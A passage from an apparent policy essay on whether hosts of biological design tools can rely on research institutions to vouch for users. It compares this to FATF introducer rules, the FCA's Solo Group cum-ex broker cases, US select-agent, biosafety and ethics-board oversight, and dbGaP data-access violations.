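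FATF's statements show that ten years after the Panama Papers, the territory had yet to convince FATF that it supervised company-formation firms well enough. The statements do not single out introducers, so we cannot tell from them whether the new rules for introducers work. Training inspectors and persuading firms that someone will read the test reports takes much longer than writing a rule about testing introducers, which a government can do in a few months.

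### Asking for an anonymous company by email

Leaks show only the conduct of firms whose files were leaked. *Global Shell Games* (2012) describes an experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman to find out how company-formation firms behave in general. Posing as consultants who wanted to incorporate confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 emails requesting an anonymous company to more than 3,700 firms in about 180 countries.

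The researchers randomly chose which version of the email each firm received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. Some supposed customers came from countries with little corruption and others from places that should have raised concerns about bribery or terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the firm asked for properly certified identity documents.

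In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens were significantly more likely to comply than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms in poorer countries also complied more often than those in rich ones. One plausible reason is that international bodies had spent years pressing the havens to tighten their rules, while the US government had left company formation largely to states that required little information about owners.

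Emails telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the emails mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made firms much less likely to demand certified documents. These results are discouraging for any scheme that depends on reminding the vetting party of its duties, especially if that party gains from approving applicants.

The finding about tax havens can be consistent with the Mossack Fonseca case because the researchers wrote to firms as strangers, without an introducer. A firm might well demand a certified passport from an unknown consultant and still take a familiar adviser's word for the surgeon in Antwerp. Firms that asked for a document might not have examined it properly. The percentages also leave out firms that never replied, some of which may have been refusing a suspicious request.

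In the comparison between rich countries and tax havens, the firms that complied best were often in the places with the worst reputations, perhaps because outsiders had been watching them. A host of biological design tools could therefore choose badly if it picked universities by their country's reputation.

### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how often reliance works, because a failed check can come to light through a leak, a fine or a trial, while a sound one leaves only a correct file. Suppose journalists expose 50 criminals among the customers whom introducers brought to a firm. That is one in ten if the introducers brought 500 customers, but one in ten thousand if they brought 500,000, and the firm's own staff might have done no better than that.

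The Mossack Fonseca figures do have a denominator, since the leak gives both the number of active companies and the share with unknown owners. But they measure how often owners' names were missing, not how often companies were used for crime. Most of the unknown owners may have been people like the surgeon, who was hiding only a holiday flat. A company with a complete file could also have belonged to a criminal who had paid someone to pose as the owner.

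A proper measurement would take a random sample of introduced customers, establish independently who owned each company, and check whether the introducer had identified the owner correctly. It would do the same for customers whom firms had checked themselves. Direct checks fail too, as the replies to Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest, so without this comparison a high failure rate among introduced customers would not show that introducers were to blame.

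If the Commission pooled the BVI's test reports, it could work out how often introducers produce a complete file within a day, but not how often the information in it is true. Hosts of design tools could do better, because a host would know how many users each university had vouched for and could itself investigate a small random sample of them before anything went wrong.

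## When the introducer gained from the customer, the Solo Group and its brokers

In 2014 and 2015, the Danish tax authority paid out about £846 million on claims linked to a group of British financial firms called the Solo Group. Sanjay Shah, a British national living in Dubai, owned the group's four firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, had authorised all four. The firms introduced hundreds of clients to London brokers, who asked few questions before taking them on. Solo had the same regulator as the brokers who trusted it, whereas Mossack Fonseca's introducers were scattered across many countries.

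### Reclaiming tax on a dividend

The state often withholds part of a company's dividend as tax before the money reaches the shareholder. A shareholder who lives abroad may be able to reclaim some of that tax under a treaty between her country and the company's. To do so, she sends the tax authority a slip from her custodian, the firm that holds her shares. On the slip, the custodian certifies that she owned the shares on the relevant date and received the dividend, and states how much tax was withheld.

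Issuing the slip is a kind of vouching, because the tax authority relies on what the custodian certifies. Solo was the custodian for the clients it introduced to brokers, so it vouched for them to both the brokers and the tax authorities.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2021) on Sapien Capital, a small broker, Solo's clients appeared to buy enormous quantities of Danish and Belgian shares on the last day on which a buyer would still receive the coming dividend. Further trades over the next days or weeks cancelled out the purchases. The FCA found no evidence that the clients had ever owned the shares or that Solo had held them, so it calls the trades "purported". Their purpose was to let Solo arrange the slips, some of which then supported tax claims. Denmark paid 94 per cent of the £899 million claimed from it, while Belgium paid 23 per cent of £188 million. The FCA does not explain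 this difference, which shows that a slip did not guarantee payment.

### How Sapien took on 166 clients

Solo relied on six brokers to execute the trades. One of them, Sapien, had 30 to 40 active clients and rarely took on more than four in a month. In 2014 it hired a team of traders who had worked with Solo at their previous firms and wanted to continue. Sapien's representatives met Solo three times that autumn and winter and left each meeting unsure what Solo wanted them to do. They still asked to join its list of brokers after the first meeting. In January 2015 they learned that about 160 clients would trade shares in orders of more than €100 million, and that Sapien could expect €600,000 to €700,000 a year in fees.

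The applications began in February. Each client sent the same email, asking Sapien to take it on and authorising one of the Solo firms to release its identity papers. Some named the wrong Solo firm. By the end of the month, Sapien had learned that the business was seasonal and feared that slow checks would make it miss the season. It accepted 166 clients, controlled by a total of 15 people. It finished on 30 April, after three months, without having met any of the clients.

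More than half of the clients were 401(k)s, a type of American retirement savings plan. In 2014, an employee under 50 and her employer could together pay in at most $52,000. Sapien had never dealt with such a plan and did not ask how one worked. The papers for one plan showed that its only beneficiary was a 19-year-old college student, who was also the only beneficiary of four others.

Forty of Solo's clients completed Sapien's standard form for new clients, which was 12 or 13 pages long, and all gave the same answers to the important questions. Each expected to make 25 trades of €100 million and reported a net worth below €2 million. Nobody at Sapien asked how each client could trade €2.5 billion with a net worth of less than a thousandth of that sum.

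Other clients complained that the form was too long, so Sapien cut it to one page. The short version left out the source of the client's money, its assets, and the number and size of the trades it expected to make. As a result, Sapien had no adequate information on the intended business of the other 126 clients. Sapien's manual required a note on the purpose of every account, but Sapien didn't complete one for any client Solo had introduced.

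The long form drew out answers that should have stopped the business. But Sapien told the FCA that it had reviewed the identity packs from Solo only to establish who the clients were. Even that review was poor. When the signature in one client's passport did not match those on three other documents, Sapien simply asked the client to sign again. The matter was described in internal messages as a "touchy subject".

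Between May and September 2015, Sapien executed purported trades worth £2.55 billion in Danish shares and £3.84 billion in Belgian shares. The trades took place on Brokermesh, an electronic platform from a company associated with Solo, where Solo's clients could trade only with each other. One order for £237 million went through in three minutes. Sapien saw no cause for concern, because Solo had to approve every trade and Sapien held none of the clients' money.

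Sapien earned £297,044 in commission, 13 per cent of its revenue for the period. Some of it came from a Dubai company called Elysium Global. When an employee chased an unpaid invoice in September, the client replied that Solo owed the money and that his companies had no bank accounts. Elysium then offered to pay. One employee found that Shah was a director of Elysium, then discussed the offer by phone with a colleague, and they agreed to "grab the money while we can". FCA staff made an unannounced visit on 3 November. Elysium's £112,840 arrived a week later, and Sapien did not give the regulator the details until 2017.

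The FCA concluded that Sapien's breaches were neither deliberate nor reckless. It set the penalty at £178,000, the amount Sapien had kept from the business after paying its traders and Solo's fees. It would have added about £41,000 as punishment, but accepted that the larger sum would make the firm insolvent.

### The other brokers and the total of fines

Mako Financial Markets did far more of this trading. It accepted 242 clients from Solo, executed purported trades worth about £92.2 billion and earned around £1.45 million in commission, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025). The FCA fined it £1,662,700 in February 2025. Automated surveillance covered about 94 per cent of the firm's trades, but none of those for Solo's clients. In June 2014, Mako executed a series of trades in a German share and reversed them within the hour. A company owned by Shah lost about €2 million, and three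 clients controlled by his business associates gained from its loss.

Sunrise Brokers, which the FCA fined in November 2021, accepted 142 of Solo's clients. TJM, the subject of a notice from the FCA (2022), accepted 311, although it previously had only about 90 clients of its own.

Mako's was the eighth and last case the FCA brought over this type of trading, known as cum-ex. When it announced the case, the FCA said its fines totalled more than £30 million and that Denmark had convicted several people over the scheme. The total appears to include £5.95 million from a case against an individual, Nailesh Teraiya, who is contesting the findings. The FCA stopped seeking that fine in March 2025, after the Danish tax authority warned that the fine could harm its own attempt to recover money from Teraiya and others. The remaining fines, on seven firms, come to about £24.5 million. The law firm Mishcon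 de Reya reports that one of them, ED&F Man Capital Markets, accounted for £17.2 million. Another, Arian Financial, challenged its penalty before a tribunal, and the FCA (2025) imposed about £289,000 instead of £744,745.

### Certificates and identity papers

Under the UK's regulation 17, then in force, a firm could rely on another firm's checks only with that firm's consent. Firms usually gave consent in an "AML certificate", a form confirming that an authorised firm had carried out due diligence on a client and allowing another firm to rely on that work. A broker who receives a copy of a client's passport without a certificate has evidence, but still has to do the checking.

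The four brokers received different things from Solo:

| Broker | Clients from Solo | What Solo supplied | Did Solo agree that the broker could rely on its checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | 166 | Identity packs and certificates | Yes, where it gave a certificate |
| TJM | 311 | Identity papers, and certificates for at least 25 clients | Yes, for those with a certificate |
| Mako | 242 | Identity papers, and introductory forms for 66 clients | No |
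| Sunrise | 142 | Identity papers | Sunrise could not show that it had |

Sapien and TJM therefore formally relied on Solo for at least some clients. Regulation 17 covers only due diligence measures, but Sapien also wrongly used the certificates instead of assessing each client's risk itself, and as a reason not to ask where the money came from. Some of the certificates were for former Solo employees, and the FCA commented that Solo could not give an unbiased view of them.

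At TJM, the 25 clients with certificates all had the same representative. That person had also sent TJM questionnaires for 25 other clients, with identical figures for income, assets and past trading. This gave TJM good reason to doubt the representative, but it accepted the 25 certificates and asked no questions about the other 25 clients. It also accepted one more client from the same source with neither a certificate nor a questionnaire.

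Mako had expected certificates from Solo, but four days after the first applications arrived in December 2013, it became clear that Solo would not issue any, so Mako would have to review all the papers itself. Solo supplied introductory forms for some clients but stopped after June 2014 because some brokers were treating them as certificates. Mako still relied on Solo because it decided that Solo's status as a group of regulated firms was reason enough, and it never sent the clients its own questionnaire. The FCA found no evidence that Mako had asked what checks Solo had made. Solo's refusal should have worried Mako more than a missing document would have, because Solo was recommending clients while declining to vouch for its checks on them.

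Sunrise's procedures required a certificate for each introduced client, but Sunrise gave the FCA no evidence that it had obtained any. It rated all of Solo's clients as low risk purely because of who had introduced them, and its rules did not require low-risk clients to explain where their money came from. Sunrise accepted 81 of Solo's clients in two days, and it had begun trading for some clients almost two weeks before it recorded any of them as accepted.

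The FCA held all four brokers responsible whether or not they had certificates, as the rule requires. A certificate still has some value because it records who claims to have checked what. A host that received only a CV and a project summary from a university would be in Mako's position, with documents to examine but no one else's judgement to rely on.

### An introducer that passed the test of supervision

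Solo formally met FATF's requirement that an introducer be supervised. The FCA even authorised the group's fourth firm, Telesto Markets, in August 2014, six months after Mako's first trades for Solo's clients. The brokers did little to check whether Solo also had measures to comply with the rules. Under British industry guidance, a firm could not decide to rely on another because of a single factor, but the FCA found that Sunrise appeared to have considered only the introducer's regulated status.

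Sunrise and TJM also assumed that other brokers they considered reputable had looked into Solo, and Sapien took comfort from the others' FCA registration. Sunrise never asked the other brokers what they had found. Hosts of design tools could make the same mistake by assuming that somebody had examined a university because it was on other hosts' lists.

Authorisation mattered more because the brokers, who needed the business, were not sceptical. Mako's trading desk got 95 to 100 per cent of its work from Solo. The equivalent part of Sunrise had been earning nothing, and Sunrise worried that Solo would drop it if it took too long over the checks. TJM's staff called the relationship the "chicken that laid the golden egg", and its board heard in March 2014 that the firm would be losing £20,000 to £25,000 a month without Solo.

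This affected one check at TJM that had begun well. In March 2014, an employee asked how a new client that was a few weeks old and had assets of £200,000 could take part in trades worth millions. TJM told a member of staff to raise this with Solo, using a "light touch". It then decided that the client must qualify, because it understood that Solo only accepted clients with at least £5 million. The FCA found no sign that TJM had verified this. TJM later executed purported trades worth about £2.6 billion for the client.

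Any introducer wants its client accepted, as the Porto law firm does. Reliance can still work if the relying party has a reason to refuse, and the brokers' legal liability should have given them one. But they saw risk mainly as losing money on a failed trade, and Solo had removed that risk. It guaranteed settlement for Mako and told Sapien that it would cancel any trade a client could not fund. Elysium later covered unpaid commissions at Sapien, Mako and Sunrise. The brokers could therefore earn money from each approval without expecting to lose any, while a refusal would have cost both them and Solo money.

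### How far the case applies to a university

Besides papers and grants, a university with access can gain new staff who want to use the tool. But it wants its researcher to do the project she has described, and if she designs something dangerous instead, the university gains nothing and may face a scandal. By contrast, according to the FCA, the trading in the Solo case existed so that Solo could arrange the slips, so honest checks would have defeated the purpose.

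A university is more like the brokers. Its checks can fail even if nobody at its research office is dishonest. Suppose the office has thirty requests for a genome-design model and a grant deadline on Friday. A professor complains that the form takes an hour, so the office drops the question about which organisms the project involves. All thirty requests go out on time, and all are probably genuine. But the host's reviewer now has no declared purpose to compare with the designs, just as Sapien had no expected trade size to compare with a €100 million order.

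An institution usually has a weaker incentive to vouch for a user than the brokers had to introduce a customer. One more user makes little difference to a large university, and the official who signs receives no commission. The incentive could be much stronger at a small institute that depends on one industrial partner, or in a department recruiting a prominent researcher who will come only if she can use a particular model.

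The FCA's comment about former employees is harder for the vouching scheme to answer. Solo's ties to some of its clients were a warning sign, but a university has such ties to nearly everyone it vouches for, because they work there. Employing a researcher helps the university know her but also creates a bias. The FCA thought Mako should have made independent enquiries about the money of Solo's clients, given their connections to Solo. A host could likewise confirm one fact with a source outside the university before opening an account for a high-risk model, for example by asking the funder whether the project exists.

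Hosts can also gain from admitting more users. A company that charges for access earns more if it trusts more universities to vouch for users, and an academic group may need many users to justify its next grant. If the host is as keen as the university to admit users, neither has much reason to refuse them, and the host doesn't even face the legal liability that the brokers did.

Some vouching institutions could resemble Solo, such as a state's front institution or a small company whose owner vouches for his own project. The signs that exposed Solo's clients were identical emails, a handful of controllers and a sudden rush of applications. A host could look for similar signs without knowing any biology. For example, an institute with twelve staff might vouch for sixty users in a month, all with the same paragraph about their research. This would catch a careless front, but not a state that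 sent one well-prepared applicant from a real laboratory.

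## How closely research institutions are themselves supervised

A host that accepts a university's word about a user needs some assurance that the university checks its people properly. For Feldman and colleagues, the existing oversight of research institutions provides that assurance. The United States has three well-documented oversight systems: a federal programme for dangerous pathogens, biosafety committees that review genetic engineering, and ethics boards that review experiments on people. They differ greatly in how often inspectors visit, and only the pathogen programme has the government check individual researchers.

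### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or ricin must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run. "Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. To register, the laboratory names a responsible official, lists everyone who will have access, and describes the work and the rooms where it will be done. Inspectors visit before the laboratory gets a certificate, which it must normally renew every three years.

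The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations in 2024, 36 per cent of them academic, according to its annual report for that year, published in September 2025. Registration can take years. Two of the 15 new applications under review in 2024 dated from 2019.

Laboratories also need approval when their research plans change. In 2024 the regulators approved 960 amendments, of which 551 modified a stated work objective or its attachments and 126 added a new objective. The regulators therefore have a fairly current description of what each laboratory is doing. A host's reviewer would need a similar description to decide whether a suspicious design fits a user's project.

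The programme examines people as well as projects. An FBI unit searches government records on everyone who applies for access, and the result is valid for three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During that year, the unit identified 18 people whom the law bars from access. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions for crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a mental condition on which a court or similar authority had ruled. Four people appealed unsuccessfully.

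That is about one refusal for every 234 approvals. The low number shows how narrow the check is, since someone with a clean record who planned to cause harm would pass. It doesn't show that the check is useless, because people who expect to fail may never apply.

The regulators carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced. Some of the 230 laboratories had more than one, so inspectors visited fewer than 196 of them. In 2025, inspectors issued 164 final reports, 88 per cent of them within the target of 30 business days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

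If a laboratory breaks the rules, the regulators can suspend or revoke its registration, refer it for possible fines or alert the FBI. In 2024 they did not suspend or revoke any registrations. They referred one laboratory for possible fines over its inventory and records, and told the FBI about 14 security matters. Nine of these were reports of missing material. In one case the laboratory later found the material, and the other eight resulted from poor record-keeping. A year without suspensions is more reassuring when inspectors visit often and laboratories have to report missing material, though it could also mean that the regulators are lenient.

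Regulators have used their stronger powers. In 2007 the CDC suspended select-agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a laboratory worker had caught brucellosis, and the university later paid $1 million. However, the infection became known because a small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, had asked for the university's records.

### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

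In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Federal rules on select agents then dealt mainly with shipments between laboratories. Congress tightened the rules in 2002, and the present programme, which uses FBI checks, began in 2003, so the letters were not a failure of those checks.

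The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The government later cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same institute. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

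No court tested that conclusion. Genetic analysis had linked the spores to a flask that Ivins was responsible for, but other people also had access to it. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not prove it. Some of his colleagues doubted that he had the time or equipment to make the powder. The Justice Department also relied on evidence that the committee did not assess, such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory.

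A separate panel, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, read Ivins's sealed medical records with a court's permission. It reported that he had a long history of psychiatric problems and had committed burglaries, and that this history would have disqualified him from his work had the Army known. Much of this was in records the Army could have obtained. The panel thought its findings supported the case against him.

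Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years after the FBI checks began. A search for convictions and formal rulings could hardly have identified him, because nobody had caught him and his treatment was private. (Most people who see a psychiatrist are not dangerous, and a rule that punished treatment would encourage scientists to avoid it.) The managers and colleagues who saw him every day had the best chance of noticing a problem.

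The case for vouching assumes that an employer knows its researchers better than an outsider does. The Army probably could have known Bruce Ivins, one of its anthrax researchers, better than the FBI did, but it didn't ask for the information. This was a failure of vetting whether or not he sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and it happened at a military laboratory with far tighter security than a university department.

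In 2012 the government added a requirement that laboratories with the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep watching for problems afterwards. In 2024 this applied to 119 of the 230 registered organisations. The FBI checks the person's record, while the employer judges their character and behaviour. The employer's part is harder for an inspector to test, because a file can show that a manager completed an assessment without showing how much the manager knew about the person.

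### Biosafety committees

Many more institutions have a biosafety committee than have select agents. *NIH Strengthens Transparency for Institutional Biosafety Committees*, published by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff, describes the committees as local bodies that review and monitor work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. An institution that receives National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for such work must have a committee, which must review all such work there, whoever funds it. The committee must have at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution.

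The committee decides how carefully a laboratory must contain an experiment and whether the staff have the training to do it safely. It doesn't search criminal records or ask about a researcher's real reasons for making a particular virus, so a host can learn little about the researcher's intentions from its approval.

NIH supervises the committees lightly. Institutions submit their committees' membership lists every year and report serious incidents, and NIH staff visit some institutions, mainly to give advice. NIH has no inspection cycle comparable to the one for select agents. It can impose a severe penalty by limiting or withdrawing an institution's funding, but it must first learn that something is wrong. In 2004 the Sunshine Project asked several hundred committees for the minutes of their meetings. It reported that many did not supply usable minutes and that some seemed to hardly ever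 meet.

Institutions must now post the minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held since 1 June 2025, with permitted redactions, and NIH publishes the names of all members, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). A host could use these records to check whether a university's committee meets, whether any member understands protein design, and whether it ever sends a project back. This would take an afternoon and tell the host more than a form confirming that the committee exists, although the minutes cover only projects that reached the committee.

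NIH (2025) announced in September 2025 that it would modernise rules that began nearly 50 years ago. It released a draft on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. According to NIH's *Request for Comment*, the draft would extend the rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards, remove some paperwork for low-risk research and strengthen the committees' role. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says that the new policy will replace the existing guidelines once it is final.

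NIH has also been considering how much to leave to the committees. For example, an NIH presentation (2026) listed two options for handling requests from laboratories to study pathogens in the two highest risk groups under lighter containment than usual. NIH could decide every request itself, or decide the first and let the committee approve later ones. The second option would be a cautious way to rely on an institution, because the committee could follow NIH's first decision.

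Neither the current rules nor the draft covers every institution a host might want to trust. According to *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, from the US Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), most of the association's members do no NIH-sponsored research, although many handle select agents and so are supervised under the select agent programme. A biotechnology company funded only by investors generally has no federal duty to set up a biosafety committee.

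### Ethics boards and the fake medical device

Ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards, decide whether experiments on people may go ahead. Most belong to universities, but a drug company can pay an independent board to review its trial. These commercial boards are the closest parallel in research to a body that would charge a fee to vouch for users.

In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress what undercover investigators found when they tested the system. Kutz ran the investigation for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes.

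The investigators first invented an ethics board whose only office was a mailbox. They registered it online with the Department of Health and Human Services and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board its plans for a trial involving invasive surgery, hoping to add one of its clinics as a test site, and five other companies made enquiries. The investigators then invented a medical device company, which named the fake board as its reviewer. The department accepted the fake company's "assurance", a promise to follow the rules on human research. Institutions must make this promise before they can receive federal money for such research.

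Finally, the fake company asked three real commercial boards to approve a trial of a device meant to help women heal after surgery. Two boards asked for so much further information that the investigators gave up. A member of one of these boards called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board thought the device was "probably very safe" and approved the trial unanimously, after asking for a consent form in simpler language. It had accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, though it could have checked the claim in a public database.

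None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged CV or medical licence. This matters more for vouching than the single approval does, because two boards examined the project carefully and still missed that the researcher did not exist. The test doesn't show how often commercial boards approve bad trials, since GAO chose three that asked for relatively little paperwork at the start.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* named the approving board as Coast, a Colorado firm. Coast said afterwards that it had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system. According to PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing*, Representative Henry Waxman said that Coast had approved all 356 trials it reviewed in five years, all but one unanimously. That record should have drawn an inspector's attention, although a high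 approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a good board may get a weak proposal improved before it votes.

The department had three employees to handle about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and they did not check whether the information was true. Officials told GAO that further checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, and that a later application for federal funding would probably expose a fraud. Yet staff at one of the boards that rejected the fake trial said the assurance number had made the company look credible. A host could make the same mistake if it treats a committee's registration as evidence of good vetting.

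### Who inspects the ethics boards

Two federal bodies inspect ethics boards. The FDA covers research on drugs, devices and other products it regulates, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research that the health department supports. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found about 2,300 boards in the United States, run by about 1,800 organisations. Only 2 per cent of the boards were commercial, but the share of investigational drug research they reviewed rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021.

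The full report from GAO shows how differently the two bodies work:

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, fiscal years 2010 to 2021 | 1,599 | 88 |
| Share inspected in an average year | About 13 per cent of organisations with boards | Less than 1 per cent of boards |
| What inspectors examine | Up to three research plans, plus minutes and procedures | 30 to 50 studies, plus minutes and one or two live meetings |
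| Findings | 4 per cent of inspections led to official action | 42 per cent found that the board had broken the rules |

The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because the FDA's 4 per cent leaves out lesser faults and OHRP mostly inspected in response to complaints. But OHRP's routine inspections found violations by the board even more often, in 52 per cent of cases. There were only 29 of these inspections, so the percentage is rough, but it still suggests that short visits miss many faults.

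Penalties were rare. Over the 12 years, the FDA imposed restrictions on eight boards, such as barring them from approving new studies or enrolling new subjects. OHRP placed no restrictions on any board or institution.

Boards also have interests of their own. Several experts told GAO that a for-profit board may lean towards approving studies quickly to please a client. In a 2015 survey that GAO cites, a quarter of the academic board members who reported a conflict of interest had voted on a study it affected, which federal rules forbid. Many boards have policies for managing the interests of the university or company that runs them, but federal rules do not require this. A university that vouches for its staff would have the same kind of interest.

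GAO asked the FDA and OHRP to work out whether they were inspecting enough. The FDA calculated that visiting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times the current number. It now plans to inspect commercial boards at least once every five years but has set no timetable for the rest, including university boards. In December 2025 the health department said that staff cuts at OHRP would slow its work on the problem.

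Some institutions also pay for accreditation. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs has accredited about 200 American organisations, sending people from similar institutions to read policies and interview staff. Experts and officials told GAO that this process focuses on paperwork and does not audit a board's meetings or decisions. Federal officials knew of no evidence that it makes boards better. An association of universities that wanted to monitor how its members vouch for users would therefore have to read actual approvals and check whether they were right, which is slower than reviewing policies and more likely to cause offence.

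### Work that exists only on a computer

Suppose the postdoctoral researcher who wants to design viruses that kill the bacteria behind a tomato disease works in the United States. If the disease is bacterial wilt, the bacterium may be a select agent, depending on the strain, in which case she would need an FBI check and a registered laboratory to grow it. If she engineered a virus to attack it, her university's biosafety committee would probably review the experiment. Before doing any of this lab work, she could spend a year generating viral genomes on a laptop without needing select-agent clearance or the committee's approval. An ethics board would not review her work at any stage, because she isn't experimenting on people.

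This is because the three systems exist to protect laboratory workers, the public and research subjects from the hazards of physical work, and a file of sequences can't infect anybody. A 2024 US policy on research with potential for misuse encouraged institutions to review computational work that might help to design dangerous pathogens, but did not require it. NIH's draft would extend the biosafety rules to more biological hazards, but not to software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues more generally that American biosecurity tools have not kept up with technology.

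Biosafety committees usually ask about air filters and protective clothing. Those questions would be little help in judging whether a request to redesign a viral protein makes sense. A committee could learn to review such projects, and some members may already be able to. But it would need people who know the models, and those people may work in the applicant's own group.

Britain comes a little closer to checking people for computational work. The Health and Safety Executive, a government regulator, inspects laboratories that use genetically modified organisms. Laboratories with certain listed pathogens and toxins must notify the Home Office, which can order them to keep a named person out. These controls also depend on physical material. But the Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign students and researchers to get government clearance before working in sensitive subjects.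 Applicants describe their planned research, which need not involve a pathogen. The scheme exempts British citizens and nationals of some allied countries, so it would miss a domestic insider like the one the FBI believed it had found at Fort Detrick.

### Which institutions would pass the banking test

Feldman and colleagues answer doubts about institutional vetting by pointing to the select-agent programme, in which the government decides which agents to regulate and whom to exclude, while laboratories control day-to-day access. They see a similar division in export controls, where universities screen foreign partners and visitors against government lists and can face penalties for mistakes.

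The programme's record gives them some support. The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers from regulated work since 2003, and no known illness among the general public. In 2024 it received 273 reports of releases, such as spills and needlesticks, none of which made anyone ill. This is mostly evidence about safety. Deliberate misuse by scientists is so rare that twenty years without a case would not prove that vetting prevented it. Still, the programme shows that thousands of researchers can keep working under government checks.

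It is a much weaker argument for a voluntary scheme. A host that copied only the institution's part would lose the FBI check, the inspector and the legal penalty, which are the parts that do not depend on the institution's good faith. The government's part is also hard to enlarge, because regulators who inspect 230 organisations would need far more staff to take on every university that uses a protein model.

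Under FATF's Recommendation 17, a bank may rely only on a third party that someone supervises for the checks in question. No American research institution meets that condition today, because nobody supervises vouching for users of design tools. Some are much nearer to it than others:

| Institution | Supervision it has now | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory registered for select agents | Regular federal inspection and FBI checks on people with access | Inspectors who also examine its vouching |
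| University with a biosafety committee but no select agents | Public minutes, annual membership lists, occasional NIH visits | Regular inspection and a way to check people |
| Hospital whose main oversight is an ethics board | Infrequent inspection of how it protects research subjects | A supervisor for a different task |
| Privately funded company with no regulated pathogens | Often none that bears on vetting researchers | A supervisor of any kind |
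| Commercial vetting body | None for this work | A supervisor, and protection from its clients' influence |

Even the first row covers fewer people than it seems to. A university's registration applies to named staff in particular rooms, so it does not cover a protein designer in the computer science building. Only about 83 of the registered organisations are academic, and many universities with excellent protein designers have no reason to keep a select agent.

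A host could limit its riskiest model to people with a current FBI check, confirmed by their laboratory's responsible official. This rule would be simple and fairly strict, but it would shut out most protein designers and admit people who already have dangerous pathogens and the skill to use them. A better arrangement would let a university register its design-tool users without registering a pathogen. Those users would undergo the same federal checks, and an inspector would read the university's vouching files. Congress would probably have to authorise this, and if the inspectors came as rarely as OHRP's do, registration would be little better evidence of supervision than the registration number GAO obtained for a mailbox.

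## What happened when institutions signed for access to controlled genetic data

No regulator checks how American universities would vouch for users of design tools, but many have been signing for researchers who want sensitive genetic data for almost twenty years. NIH keeps such data in the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), an archive of genetic and health information from research participants. Anyone can read about a study there, but individual records go only to researchers whose institutions co-sign the request. UK Biobank, a British charity that holds similar data on 500,000 volunteers, has each institution sign a contract. NIH has published a list of dbGaP violations, and in 2026 UK Biobank had to explain publicly how its volunteers' records came to be offered for sale.

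### From application to approval at dbGaP

NCBI, the NIH centre that runs the archive, and NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* describe the same sequence:

1. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, logs in, chooses datasets and describes the research she wants to do. She also names a senior IT official at her institution who can answer for its computer security.
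2. The system sends the request to the institution's signing official, who reviews it, approves it and co-signs.
3. A Data Access Committee at NIH checks that the research fits the limits on each dataset. If participants agreed only to research on heart disease, for example, the committee should refuse a study of alcohol dependence.
4. Once the committee approves, the researcher can download the data. She reports each year on how she has used it and has to renew her access if she wants to continue.

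The signing official can legally bind the institution and usually works in the office that handles its grants. Under the model agreement NIH (2012) used, the institution certified that the researcher was in good standing, with no known sanctions, and was eligible to do independent research. According to NIH, the institution is a party to the current agreement, along with the researcher and NIH.

The institution therefore vouches mainly for the person, while NIH judges the purpose. Feldman and colleagues would have the institution do both. A grants officer can easily confirm that someone works at the university and is not under sanction, but it is harder to judge whether a project makes scientific sense. At dbGaP, NIH considers that question after the officer does.

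### Thirty-eight violations in eleven years

By 1 July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and recorded 38 violations, or one for every 1,113 approvals, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. The page still gives the 2018 figures.

The rate looks even better for researchers once the cases are separated. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes all 38, and many were not the fault of anyone an institution had signed for:

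| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Errors in preparing or submitting data | 7 |
| Mistakes by NIH's software or committees in giving access | 11 |
| Approved users doing research they had not described, or not yet had approved | 7 |
| Approved users sharing, moving or storing data improperly | 6 |
| Security faults | 2 |
| Problems with publication before an agreed date | 5 |

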